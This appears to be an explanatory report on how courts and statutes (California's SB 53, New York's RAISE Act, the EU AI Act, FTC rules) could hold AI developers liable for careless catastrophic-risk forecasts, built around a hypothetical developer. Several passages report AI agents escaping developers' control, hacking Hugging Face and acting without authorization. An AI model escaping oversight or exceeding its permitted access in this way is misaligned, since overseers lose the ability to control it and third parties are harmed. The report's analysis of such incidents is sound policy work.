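- deploying advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers;
- deploying AI that its developers may be unable to contain.

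The nonprofits also argue that the companies have created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with public health or the use of property. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems. The order they seek would also prohibit AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems.

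The complaint, which Platkin LLP published, begins with the July escape of OpenAI's agents and similar incidents. The plaintiffs then cite statements by executives, including Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Musk's reference to "civilization destruction". They also quote a Google DeepMind paper in which researchers wrote that human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and might cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity". From Meta, they quote only a milder statement by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns".

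Among these executives, only Amodei gave a probability. The plaintiffs quote him as estimating a chance of about 25% that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". Nolan reported a range of 10% to 25% for the narrower event that AI destroys humanity, so the judge would first have to establish what Amodei was predicting. Both versions cover the whole industry and have no end date. Anthropic could argue that its own models contribute only part of the risk, or that the future would be more dangerous if cautious developers stopped and others continued.

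The predictions are better evidence of what the executives knew. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held former makers of lead paint liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted it for use inside homes while actually knowing it was dangerous. The nonprofits similarly allege that AI developers knew that what they were building was dangerous. But lead paint was already poisoning children, whereas most of the catastrophes the executives described have not happened. The plaintiffs' evidence of actual harm consists of hacking and other unauthorized acts by AI agents, which would more easily justify an order to contain agents than a ban on more capable models.

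Meta declined to comment when the suit was filed, and the other companies did not immediately respond. Bot Mutiny found no filed response or ruling as of November 13, and none is publicly known as of early December. Developers face this suit for going ahead despite their forecasts, but in a separate suit, plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

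### Criminals and purely financial losses

A victim can prove that harm was foreseeable and still lose. If a criminal uses Larkfield's model to injure someone, the company may argue that the criminal caused the injury. That argument would be weak if the misuse was foreseeable, and Larkfield's safety case includes an estimate of how often criminals will try to misuse the model. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, because they considered liability undesirable or too hard to administer. States have differed on the liability of gun manufacturers and may also differ on that of AI developers.

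If the model acted on its own, Larkfield might cite that autonomy to avoid liability. Ramakrishnan notes that a 2025 California law bars this defense.

The type of loss can be a bigger obstacle. When gas leaked from a storage site in Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court ruled in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that these businesses could not recover purely financial losses through a negligence claim. If much of the billion-dollar loss in Larkfield's forecast is also purely financial, which it might be, Larkfield could owe many of the victims nothing even if it was careless under the Hand formula.

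Ramakrishnan proposes to extend the duty of care to some of these losses. Developers would have to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person committed them, such as defrauding a customer. He would also let a jury infer negligence from a model's clear malfunction alone, for example if it encouraged a user to commit suicide. Plaintiffs could then reach a jury without finding an incriminating forecast or hiring an expert to interpret it. He thinks willing experts may be scarce because many have worked at the leading AI companies or depend on them for access to models.

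### Does the threat of liability make developers safer?

In 2024 Ramakrishnan was more optimistic about lawsuits. In a *Wall Street Journal* opinion article headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", he suggested that detailed regulation might be premature. With van der Merwe and Anderljung, he argued that tort law could fill the gap until regulation arrived and supplement it afterward. Courts can adapt to new technology case by case, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than a single regulator. The threat of damages can also encourage developers to do more than regulations require.

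Recent events are consistent with this view. In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The suit may have contributed to the pause, but OpenAI also had strong reasons for it after the Hugging Face incident.

Ramakrishnan now calls after-the-fact liability inadequate and "in certain respects perverse". He worries mainly that it discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. This happens in other industries too, but he considers it especially troubling in AI because the leading companies have so much of the expertise that society relies on them to discover the dangers.

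Developers must know what a careful company would know, so Larkfield cannot escape liability just by refusing to look. This rule weakens the objection but does not remove the incentive to avoid the analysis. A plaintiff who finds a memo with the 5% figure can show it to the jury. If Larkfield never did the analysis, the plaintiff has to reconstruct it with experts, and Larkfield's experts will disagree. Ignorance also protects managers from most claims for punitive damages, unless they deliberately avoided learning the truth.

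Ramakrishnan's other concern is insolvency. Suppose Larkfield has assets of $50 billion and its model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss to society is $1 billion a year, but Larkfield can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year. It would have no financial reason to spend $200 million a year on a safeguard that prevented the disaster.

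A company that has already caused a disaster might become even more reckless. Suppose Larkfield learns that it will owe $60 billion, which would leave its shareholders with nothing. It can rush to release a new model that has an even chance of earning $30 billion or causing another $100 billion of damage. If the gamble succeeds, Larkfield pays its debts and the shareholders keep $20 billion. If it fails, they are no worse off. On average, society loses $35 billion. Ramakrishnan calls this "gambling for resurrection" and thinks the race to build superhuman AI could make it catastrophic.

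Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes to deal with insolvency by making developers pay earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that arise from the same kind of risk as an uninsurable catastrophe. If Larkfield also had a 10% yearly chance of a $10 million accident of that kind, a court could add $10 billion in punitive damages. This would raise Larkfield's expected payment by $1 billion a year, the full expected cost of the catastrophe.

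Such an award would be 1,000 times the actual harm, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. The court setting the award would also need a credible probability for a disaster that had never happened. Larkfield's own forecast would be the obvious source, and because a higher forecast would mean a larger award, Larkfield would have a strong reason to publish a low one.

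Ramakrishnan considers other changes a legislature could make. A developer that injured someone might owe extra damages if it had not tried to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its directors and officers might have to pay personally if they had used no such evaluators. The same penalties could apply if the developer had omitted a safeguard that even one comparable company used and that would plausibly have prevented the disaster. This standard would be stricter than the one in *The T.J. Hooper*.

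These rules would increase developers' liability for ignorance of their models' risks, but Ramakrishnan doubts they would be enough. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate those risks and give government officials or independent firms the power to check their work before anyone gets hurt.

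## Statutes that govern what developers say about catastrophic risk

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and banned them from misleading the public about those risks. The state can seek a penalty for a misleading statement even if the developer sincerely believed it and nobody relied on it or lost money because of it. New York, the European Union and the US Federal Trade Commission have rules that can also apply to honest but careless statements.

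### California's "and"

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) added section 22757.12(e) to the state's Business and Professions Code. Under this section, a frontier developer, one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, may not make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead about whether they follow their frontier AI framework, the safety rules they must write and publish.

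The ban exempts only a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". If Larkfield's estimate of a 0.1% yearly chance of a billion-dollar loss is within the scope of the law and turns out to be materially misleading, honesty alone would not exempt it. The estimate must also have been reasonable.

| | Larkfield believed the 0.1% | Larkfield privately believed 2% |
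|---|---|---|
| It had done a careful analysis that supported 0.1% | Exempt | Violation |
| Its testers had skipped an obvious attack | Violation | Violation |

In the bottom-left case, Larkfield broke the law because it was negligent, even though it was neither dishonest nor reckless. Rule 175 of the securities regulations uses a similar test, but only to protect projections from liability.

The exemption was a concession to the bill's opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill. Without it, a developer could have broken the law with a misleading statement that any careful company would have made. Legislators therefore replaced something close to strict liability with a negligence standard, but they did not require proof that the developer knew its statement was misleading. They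 also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Those audits would have given the state outside evidence about whether a developer's claims were reasonable.

SB 53 does not specify who has to prove that a statement was reasonable, although it does assign the burden of proof in whistleblower cases. Once a whistleblower shows that their disclosure contributed to their punishment, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. California courts usually require whoever claims an exemption to prove that it applies, as the state's highest court did in *Simpson Strong-Tie v. Gore* (2010). Under that rule, the developer would have to justify its forecast, which seems fair because it has the evidence. But the developer could point to another passage in the committee's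 analysis, which treats an honest and reasonable statement as not being a "false or misleading statement" at all. On that reading, the state would have to prove that the statement was unreasonable.

### Which forecasts the ban covers

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things in that incident:

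- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Foreseeability therefore matters before anyone asks whether the statement was reasonable. A developer that overlooked a danger could argue that the danger was unforeseeable, and that its reassuring statements were therefore not about a catastrophic risk. That defense should fail if a careful developer would have noticed the danger.

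The risk that Larkfield put at 0.1% might fall outside the definition for other reasons. The estimate is about criminals who use Larkfield's model for cyberattacks, and if they direct the attacks themselves, the model is not acting without human oversight. Also, much of the billion dollars might be lost sales, which may not count as property damage. SB 53 explicitly excludes a fall in the value of shares.

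SB 53's ban may not cover Larkfield's prediction that its next model will stay below the dangerous-capability threshold for 12 months. The ban covers statements about a developer's "frontier models", which SB 53 defines as models that have already been trained, and the next model may not exist yet. The state could reply that the prediction is about how Larkfield manages catastrophic risk, which the ban also covers, because the company uses the threshold to decide when to add safeguards.

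A developer that carelessly exaggerated the danger from its own model could also break the law, because the statement could be misleading. But a warning about AI in general, such as Amodei's about a botnet, is probably not a statement about the company's own models.

When developers with more than $500 million in revenue release a new frontier model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They do not have to publish a probability or predict when a future model will become dangerous. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they keep the original for five years, so the state could compare a published conclusion with the evidence the developer removed.

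### A small penalty and an older law

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. Smaller frontier developers must also obey the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no penalty if they don't.

The penalty is too small to influence many decisions. If a proper analysis would delay Larkfield's launch by a month and cost it $200 million in sales, the company would lose less money by publishing the careless forecast and paying the $1 million.

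SB 53 does not let investors or injured people claim damages, but it leaves their other rights intact. Someone who lost money because of a violation might be able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let private plaintiffs use that law to sue over violations of a federal banking statute that they could not enforce directly. A successful plaintiff could get an injunction and their money back.

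The attorney general can also use the Unfair Competition Law, and its penalties can be much larger even though the maximum is only $2,500 per violation. Judges can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh. If Larkfield sent a misleading safety claim to 400,000 customers in California and a judge counted each message, the maximum would be

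400,000 × $2,500 = $1 billion.

The older law also has no exemption for honest and reasonable statements. The state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive its intended audience.

### Complaints and investigations so far

As of early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it launched its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk and the group thought the company had not followed its own framework. OpenAI denied the accusation. The dispute was not about whether OpenAI had made a careless prediction.

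The escape of OpenAI's agents in July exposed a gap in California's SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the attack on Hugging Face serious enough to trigger the law's reporting requirement. Legislators had narrowed several categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which for loss of control means death or bodily injury. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

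California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sued OpenAI on November 16. The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant supervision, but missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. He also says OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", so he is using the company's general warnings as evidence against its assurances about its own testing.

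Bonta mostly attacks assurances about present facts, such as whether anyone was monitoring the tests, so the court may never have to judge a forecast. One of the easiest allegations to check, reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), is that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. If that is true, the state sued without seeing most of the records that would show how carefully OpenAI assessed its risks.

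An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, objected that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI company has identified. The spokesperson added that the company had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

### New York and Illinois

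New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 banned developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements in or about their safety documents. Larkfield would not have violated that rule if it had sincerely believed its 0.1% estimate. The legislature then amended the act under an agreement with Governor Kathy Hochul. The new text closely follows SB 53, so an honest but unreasonable statement would probably violate New York's law too.

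The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. As in California, the attorney general enforces the law, and private plaintiffs cannot sue under it. New York is creating an office within its financial regulator that can issue rules for developers. Such rules could eventually give courts a clearer idea of what a reasonable risk assessment contains.

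The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois with California and New York because its law also focuses on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on putting such laws into practice, says that California's SB 53 inspired the New York and Illinois laws. It describes the approach as trusting developers, who have much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims. The report concludes that California still needs to improve its ability to evaluate models and make sure that it hears about serious incidents. Until then, a careless forecast may go unnoticed unless an employee reports it or something goes wrong.

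### Europe asks for a timeline

The European Union is unusual in asking developers for capability forecasts. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks such as those to public health and safety. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

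Under that chapter, a developer divides each systemic risk into tiers, usually defined by what a model can do. It then estimates when it reasonably expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and draw on forecasts by other companies. But it has to justify the estimate and explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

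Larkfield, whose current model is 20 points below the threshold, could estimate that it will cross the threshold in 10 to 13 months if scores rise by 1.5 to 2 points a month. It would also have to explain why it expected the trend to continue. A bare prediction that nothing will happen for 12 months would not be enough.

The code also calls for developers to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, in numbers or words. Before releasing a model, they have to explain why they consider its risks acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. They send these explanations to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

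The Commission can fine a developer that breaks its duties under the AI Act "intentionally or negligently". It can impose the same fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larkfield had revenue of €20 billion, it could owe up to €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a violation in California.

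Because the code is voluntary, a bad timeline would not automatically lead to a fine. The Commission would have to show that Larkfield's carelessness amounted to a failure to assess the risk properly, or that the company had misled officials who asked about it. The Commission has been able to fine these companies since August 2, 2026, but was not known to have done so by early December. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, into compliance.

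### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission enforces a US law against deceptive business practices. Since a 1972 case against the drug company Pfizer, it has held that advertisers need a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. Under a 1984 policy statement, the amount of evidence required depends on the kind of claim and product, the cost of getting the evidence, the consequences if the claim is wrong, and what experts in the field would consider adequate. A company that advertises a particular kind of proof, as in "tests show", must have that proof.

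This rule applies even when a careless forecast turns out to be right. If Larkfield advertised the 0.1% figure without doing any analysis and later research confirmed it, Larkfield would still have misled customers, who would have assumed it had evidence when it advertised the figure. Under SB 53, the state would first have to argue that the correct figure was false or misleading.

The FTC has already applied the rule to AI. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised that its software could identify AI-written text with 98% accuracy. According to the agency, the figure was 53% on general writing, because the developer had trained the software mainly on academic work. Workado agreed to stop making such claims without reliable evidence. Catastrophe forecasts are harder to test than a detector's accuracy, and the experts whose views would set the standard disagree about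 them. But the FTC could still ask whether a developer had done the tests mentioned in its sales material.

The rule covers only claims that matter to customers, so it does not apply to a safety case that Larkfield sends only to a regulator. Customers cannot enforce the rule themselves. The FTC can usually seek fines only after it wins an order against a company and the company breaks that order. In *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the agency's main way of recovering customers' money. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the FTC was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers, but no resulting case over a risk forecast is known.

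| Law | Can it apply to an honest but careless statement? | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Yes, in answers to formal requests or as part of a poor risk assessment | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
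| FTC substantiation rule | Yes, in claims to customers | FTC | Usually none for a first violation |

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In November Representative Lori Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would create a federal minimum standard and add a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. California's SB 53 has no such category. A developer's statement about how much AI speeds up its own research, such as Anthropic's announcement that it had met its threshold for faster AI development, therefore does not clearly count as a statement about catastrophic risk under that law. Hashim and colleagues also report new proposals in California for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. Monitors could check a developer's claims against its records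 without waiting for a lawsuit.

### The free-speech objection

A developer facing a penalty for a careless forecast would probably invoke the First Amendment. Its best argument is that the danger from AI is a matter of scientific and political debate, in which the government should not punish people for reaching the wrong conclusion.

The leading case is *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), about two drugs that help premature babies breathe. The maker of one drug paid for a study, and the resulting journal article reported that fewer babies died on that drug than on ONY's. ONY sued for false advertising, alleging that the article left out data that would have explained the difference. The federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim. It held that a conclusion cannot be false advertising if it concerns a question on which scientists legitimately disagree, is drawn from honest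 data, and is published with an accurate description of the data and method. It also allowed the companies selling the drug to repeat the article's conclusions in their marketing.

Larkfield could use this reasoning if it published the three inputs behind its 0.1% and explained where each came from. Other researchers could then challenge the numbers, as scientists normally do. Larkfield could not use this reasoning if it had claimed that its testers tried a dozen attacks when they tried only three. The reasoning would also be weaker for a heavily redacted safety case, because readers could not see enough of the method to judge it.

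The state replies that companies have much less freedom of speech when they are selling something. Under *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980), misleading commercial speech has no First Amendment protection. In *Eastman Chemical v. PlastiPure* (2014), PlastiPure had told customers that Eastman's plastic released chemicals that act like estrogen. PlastiPure relied on *ONY* and argued that the science was unsettled. The appeals court upheld an order against PlastiPure because it had made the claim in sales material rather than in a scientific debate.

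California courts define commercial speech broadly. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's highest court held that Nike's press releases and letters defending conditions in its overseas factories could be commercial speech, because Nike was speaking to potential customers about its own operations, which it was in a good position to check. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it without deciding it, and the case settled. A California judge could apply the same reasoning to a developer that reassures customers about its testing.

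SB 53 would be harder to apply to an executive's essay about AI policy. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat false statements as unprotected simply because they are false. The Court has allowed states to impose liability for negligence when a newspaper defames a private person, but defamation has an identifiable victim. For a statement about AI's dangers in general, judges might require proof that the speaker was at least reckless. They might also make the state prove that the statement was false or unreasonable, regardless of what SB 53 requires.

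Developers could also object to having to publish risk assessments at all. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because the reports would reveal their opinions on controversial subjects. California could distinguish SB 53 by arguing that it requires developers to report the physical dangers of their own products, as many safety laws do. But forecasting an unprecedented catastrophe involves more opinion than listing a drug's side effects.

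No court is known to have ruled on these questions for SB 53. A judge could treat statements differently, for example by upholding a penalty for a safety sheet that Larkfield gave to customers but protecting its chief executive's essay. SB 53 is severable, so if a court strikes down one part or application of it, the rest stays in force.

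## How a court could decide that a probability was careless

Suppose Larkfield's model causes a billion-dollar loss within a year of its release. The victims' lawyers tell the jury that the 0.1% forecast was obviously wrong. Larkfield answers that an event with a 0.1% yearly chance happens about once in a thousand years, and this was the unlucky year. The jury can't dismiss that answer, but it can treat the loss as evidence about the forecast.

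### What one disaster proves

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the yearly risk was either Larkfield's 0.1% or the 5% that a more careful forecaster might have estimated. The loss was 50 times likelier if 5% was right. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, the jury should multiply its earlier odds by that ratio. If the odds that 5% was right were 1 to 20 before the loss, they become

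(1 ÷ 20) × (0.05 ÷ 0.001) = 5 ÷ 2.

Odds of 5 to 2 are a probability of about 71%. The answer depends heavily on where the jury starts.

| Odds that 5% was right, before the loss | Probability that 5% was right, after the loss |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 to 100 | 33% |
| 1 to 20 | 71% |
| 1 to 5 | 91% |

The loss makes 5% the more likely figure only if the starting odds in its favor were better than 1 to 50. Those odds must come from other evidence, such as Larkfield's test records and the attacks its staff tried. The loss therefore helps a plaintiff little without evidence about the method, but a lot if the plaintiff can show that testers skipped an obvious attack. A year without a loss would hardly have helped Larkfield, because it would have lowered the probability that 5% was right only from 4.8% to 4.5%.

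Even if 5% was right, Larkfield may not have been careless. The law review essay *Hindsight Evidence* separates two inferences. The outcome must tend to show that the estimate was wrong, and a wrong estimate must tend to show that the forecaster was unreasonable. Suppose 60% of forecasters who say 0.1% when the right figure is 5% have been careless, and the rest missed something any competent tester would have missed. The probability that Larkfield made a careless error is then 0.71 × 0.6, or about 43%. A civil plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, so 43% would fall short.

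The second inference is stronger when the forecaster had private information. Sanchirico's *Finding Error* (2003) argues that a court can rationally infer from an accident what a defendant should have expected, if the defendant was in a position to know and now has a reason not to be candid. Frontier developers often meet both conditions.

### Scoring a forecaster's record

A court could learn more from many forecasts than from one. A common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

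Suppose three people each forecast whether AI models will pass ten tests within six months, and the models pass eight.

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 80% for every test | 0.16 |
| 99% for every test | 0.196 |
| 90% for the eight passes, 10% for the two failures | 0.01 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because 80% of the events happened, but unlike the third, could not tell the passes from the failures. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) calls the ability to tell them apart "resolution" and describes it, along with calibration, as a key component of the Brier score.

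The score is nearly useless for Larkfield's single catastrophe. After the loss, a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.998 and a forecast of 5% scores 0.903, so both look terrible. A hundred comparable, independent forecasts would make it possible to tell the two probabilities apart. The chance of no such loss in all hundred cases would be 90% if 0.1% were right each time, but only 0.6% if 5% were right.

There are not a hundred comparable AI catastrophes to study. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends scoring forecasters on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away and giving more weight to the long-range predictions of those who do well. Larkfield's forecast that its next model will stay below the dangerous-capability threshold for 12 months could be scored this way. A developer that published a probability with every such forecast would build a record that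 a court could use.

However, a good short-range record may be weak evidence that the 0.1% estimate was sound. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions to resolve and their estimates of long-term risks. Larkfield could not prove that its catastrophe estimate was sound by showing that it predicted test scores well.

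### Judging a decision after the accident

People who know how something turned out tend to think they could have predicted it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about historical events, including a nineteenth-century war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimate how likely each possible outcome had been. When he told people that a particular outcome had occurred, they gave it a higher probability, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

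In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested this hindsight bias in a negligence case. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording with slides about a city deciding whether to employ a drawbridge operator in winter, when ice or debris could get stuck under the bridge and cause a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so under the Hand formula the operator was worth paying for if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

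One group acted as a planning committee before any flood, while the others acted as jurors after the city had declined to hire an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. They all heard almost identical testimony.

| Group | Share who thought the city should hire, or should have hired, an operator |
|---|---|
| Planning committee, before any flood | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Jurors, after the flood | 57.7% (15 of 26) |
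| Jurors whom the judge also warned about hindsight | 56.0% (14 of 25) |

The judge told both groups of jurors to consider only the information available when the city made its decision, which is the usual legal rule. Neither this instruction nor the extra warning to think of ways that events could have gone differently removed the gap.

Some of the increase could be rational. A juror who thought that yearly risks of 5% and 15% were equally plausible should, after a flood, find 15% three times as plausible as 5%, which raises the average estimate from 10% to 12.5%. But the judge had asked what the city could have known, which did not include the flood. A real jury might also behave differently. The participants were students, decided alone, and received no instructions on the burden of proof. Kamin and Rachlinski suspected that the lack of instructions might have exaggerated the effect.

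Larkfield's jurors would face much the same question, but with a threshold of 1% instead of 10%, because its $10 million monitoring system becomes worth the cost at a 1% risk. The Jury Expert explains that people who know an outcome pay more attention to facts that fit it and discount those that don't. One worried email from a Larkfield tester could therefore seem more important after the loss than it did before, among hundreds of reassuring test results.

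### What judges do about hindsight

Judges often say they will not evaluate a decision with "the 20/20 vision of hindsight", but they disagree about what that requires. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), a police officer had shot a driver who reached into his coat. A majority of the federal appeals court in Chicago held that the jury should not learn that the driver was unarmed, because the officer hadn't known it. The dissenters thought this fact could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer.

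Federal judges can exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. *Hindsight Evidence* argues that they should let juries hear about outcomes more often, because bad decisions tend to produce worse results. In a suit over a catastrophe, the judge can hardly keep the outcome from the jury, since the plaintiff has to prove that harm occurred. Courts often hold one trial on fault and another on damages, which keeps the size of the loss out of the first trial, though jurors would still know that something had gone wrong.

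Kamin and Rachlinski suggested a form on which jurors write down other ways events could have turned out. In the studies where this kind of exercise reduced hindsight bias, participants had to state the alternatives, not just imagine them. Replacing the jury with a judge may not help much, because judges are also prone to the bias.

Judges can do more about the experts whom each side hires. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about birth defects and an anti-nausea drug, the Supreme Court told federal judges to admit scientific testimony only if the method behind it is reliable. They can ask:

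- whether anyone can test the method, and has;
- whether other scientists have reviewed it;
- how often it gives wrong answers;
- whether standards control how experts use it;
- whether it is generally accepted in the field.

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's role to testimony from engineers and other experts, and let judges choose whichever of these questions suit the case. An expert who testifies that the right figure for Larkfield was 5% would struggle to answer the third question, because nobody has measured the error rate of AI catastrophe forecasts. An expert who defends 0.1% would have the same problem, but excluding both experts would hurt the plaintiff more, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof.

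California's state courts have a similar rule, and their leading case was about a forecast. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a small maker of dental implants wanted an expert to testify that it had lost between $220 million and $1.2 billion in profits. He based these figures on a comparison with the largest firms in the industry, on the theory that the company was just as innovative. The California Supreme Court held that the trial judge had rightly excluded the testimony as speculation.

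The plaintiff would do better with an expert who testifies on a narrower question. A cybersecurity specialist could run the attack that Larkfield's testers skipped, show that it defeats the safeguards, and explain that competent testers already knew about it when Larkfield made its forecast. As in the Australian cases on traffic models and credit ratings, the testimony would be about what went into the forecast, so the expert would not have to say what the correct probability was.

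### What a careful AI forecaster could have known

Larkfield might argue that everyone gets AI wrong, and the record partly supports this. But the record also shows that most forecasters have underestimated what models would be able to do, and a careful developer would have known that by 2026.

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters gave probabilities for results on three AI benchmarks and for when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters gave a probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated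 benchmark progress between 2021 and 2023.

Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey of 421 people, most of whom worked in AI or had studied it and expected rapid progress.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
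| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters' largest error on a benchmark was in cybersecurity, the subject of Larkfield's 0.1% estimate. Epoch AI attributes this partly to some forecasters judging the test to be hard without extending the existing trend. OpenAI also raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during the year, which the median forecaster had given only a 30% chance.

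A risk forecast can be out of date on the day it is published if it misjudges what AI can already do. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median participant did not expect that to happen until after 2030. The researchers then ran the test and found that AI models already matched such a team, so by the experts' own reasoning the yearly risk was 1.5%.

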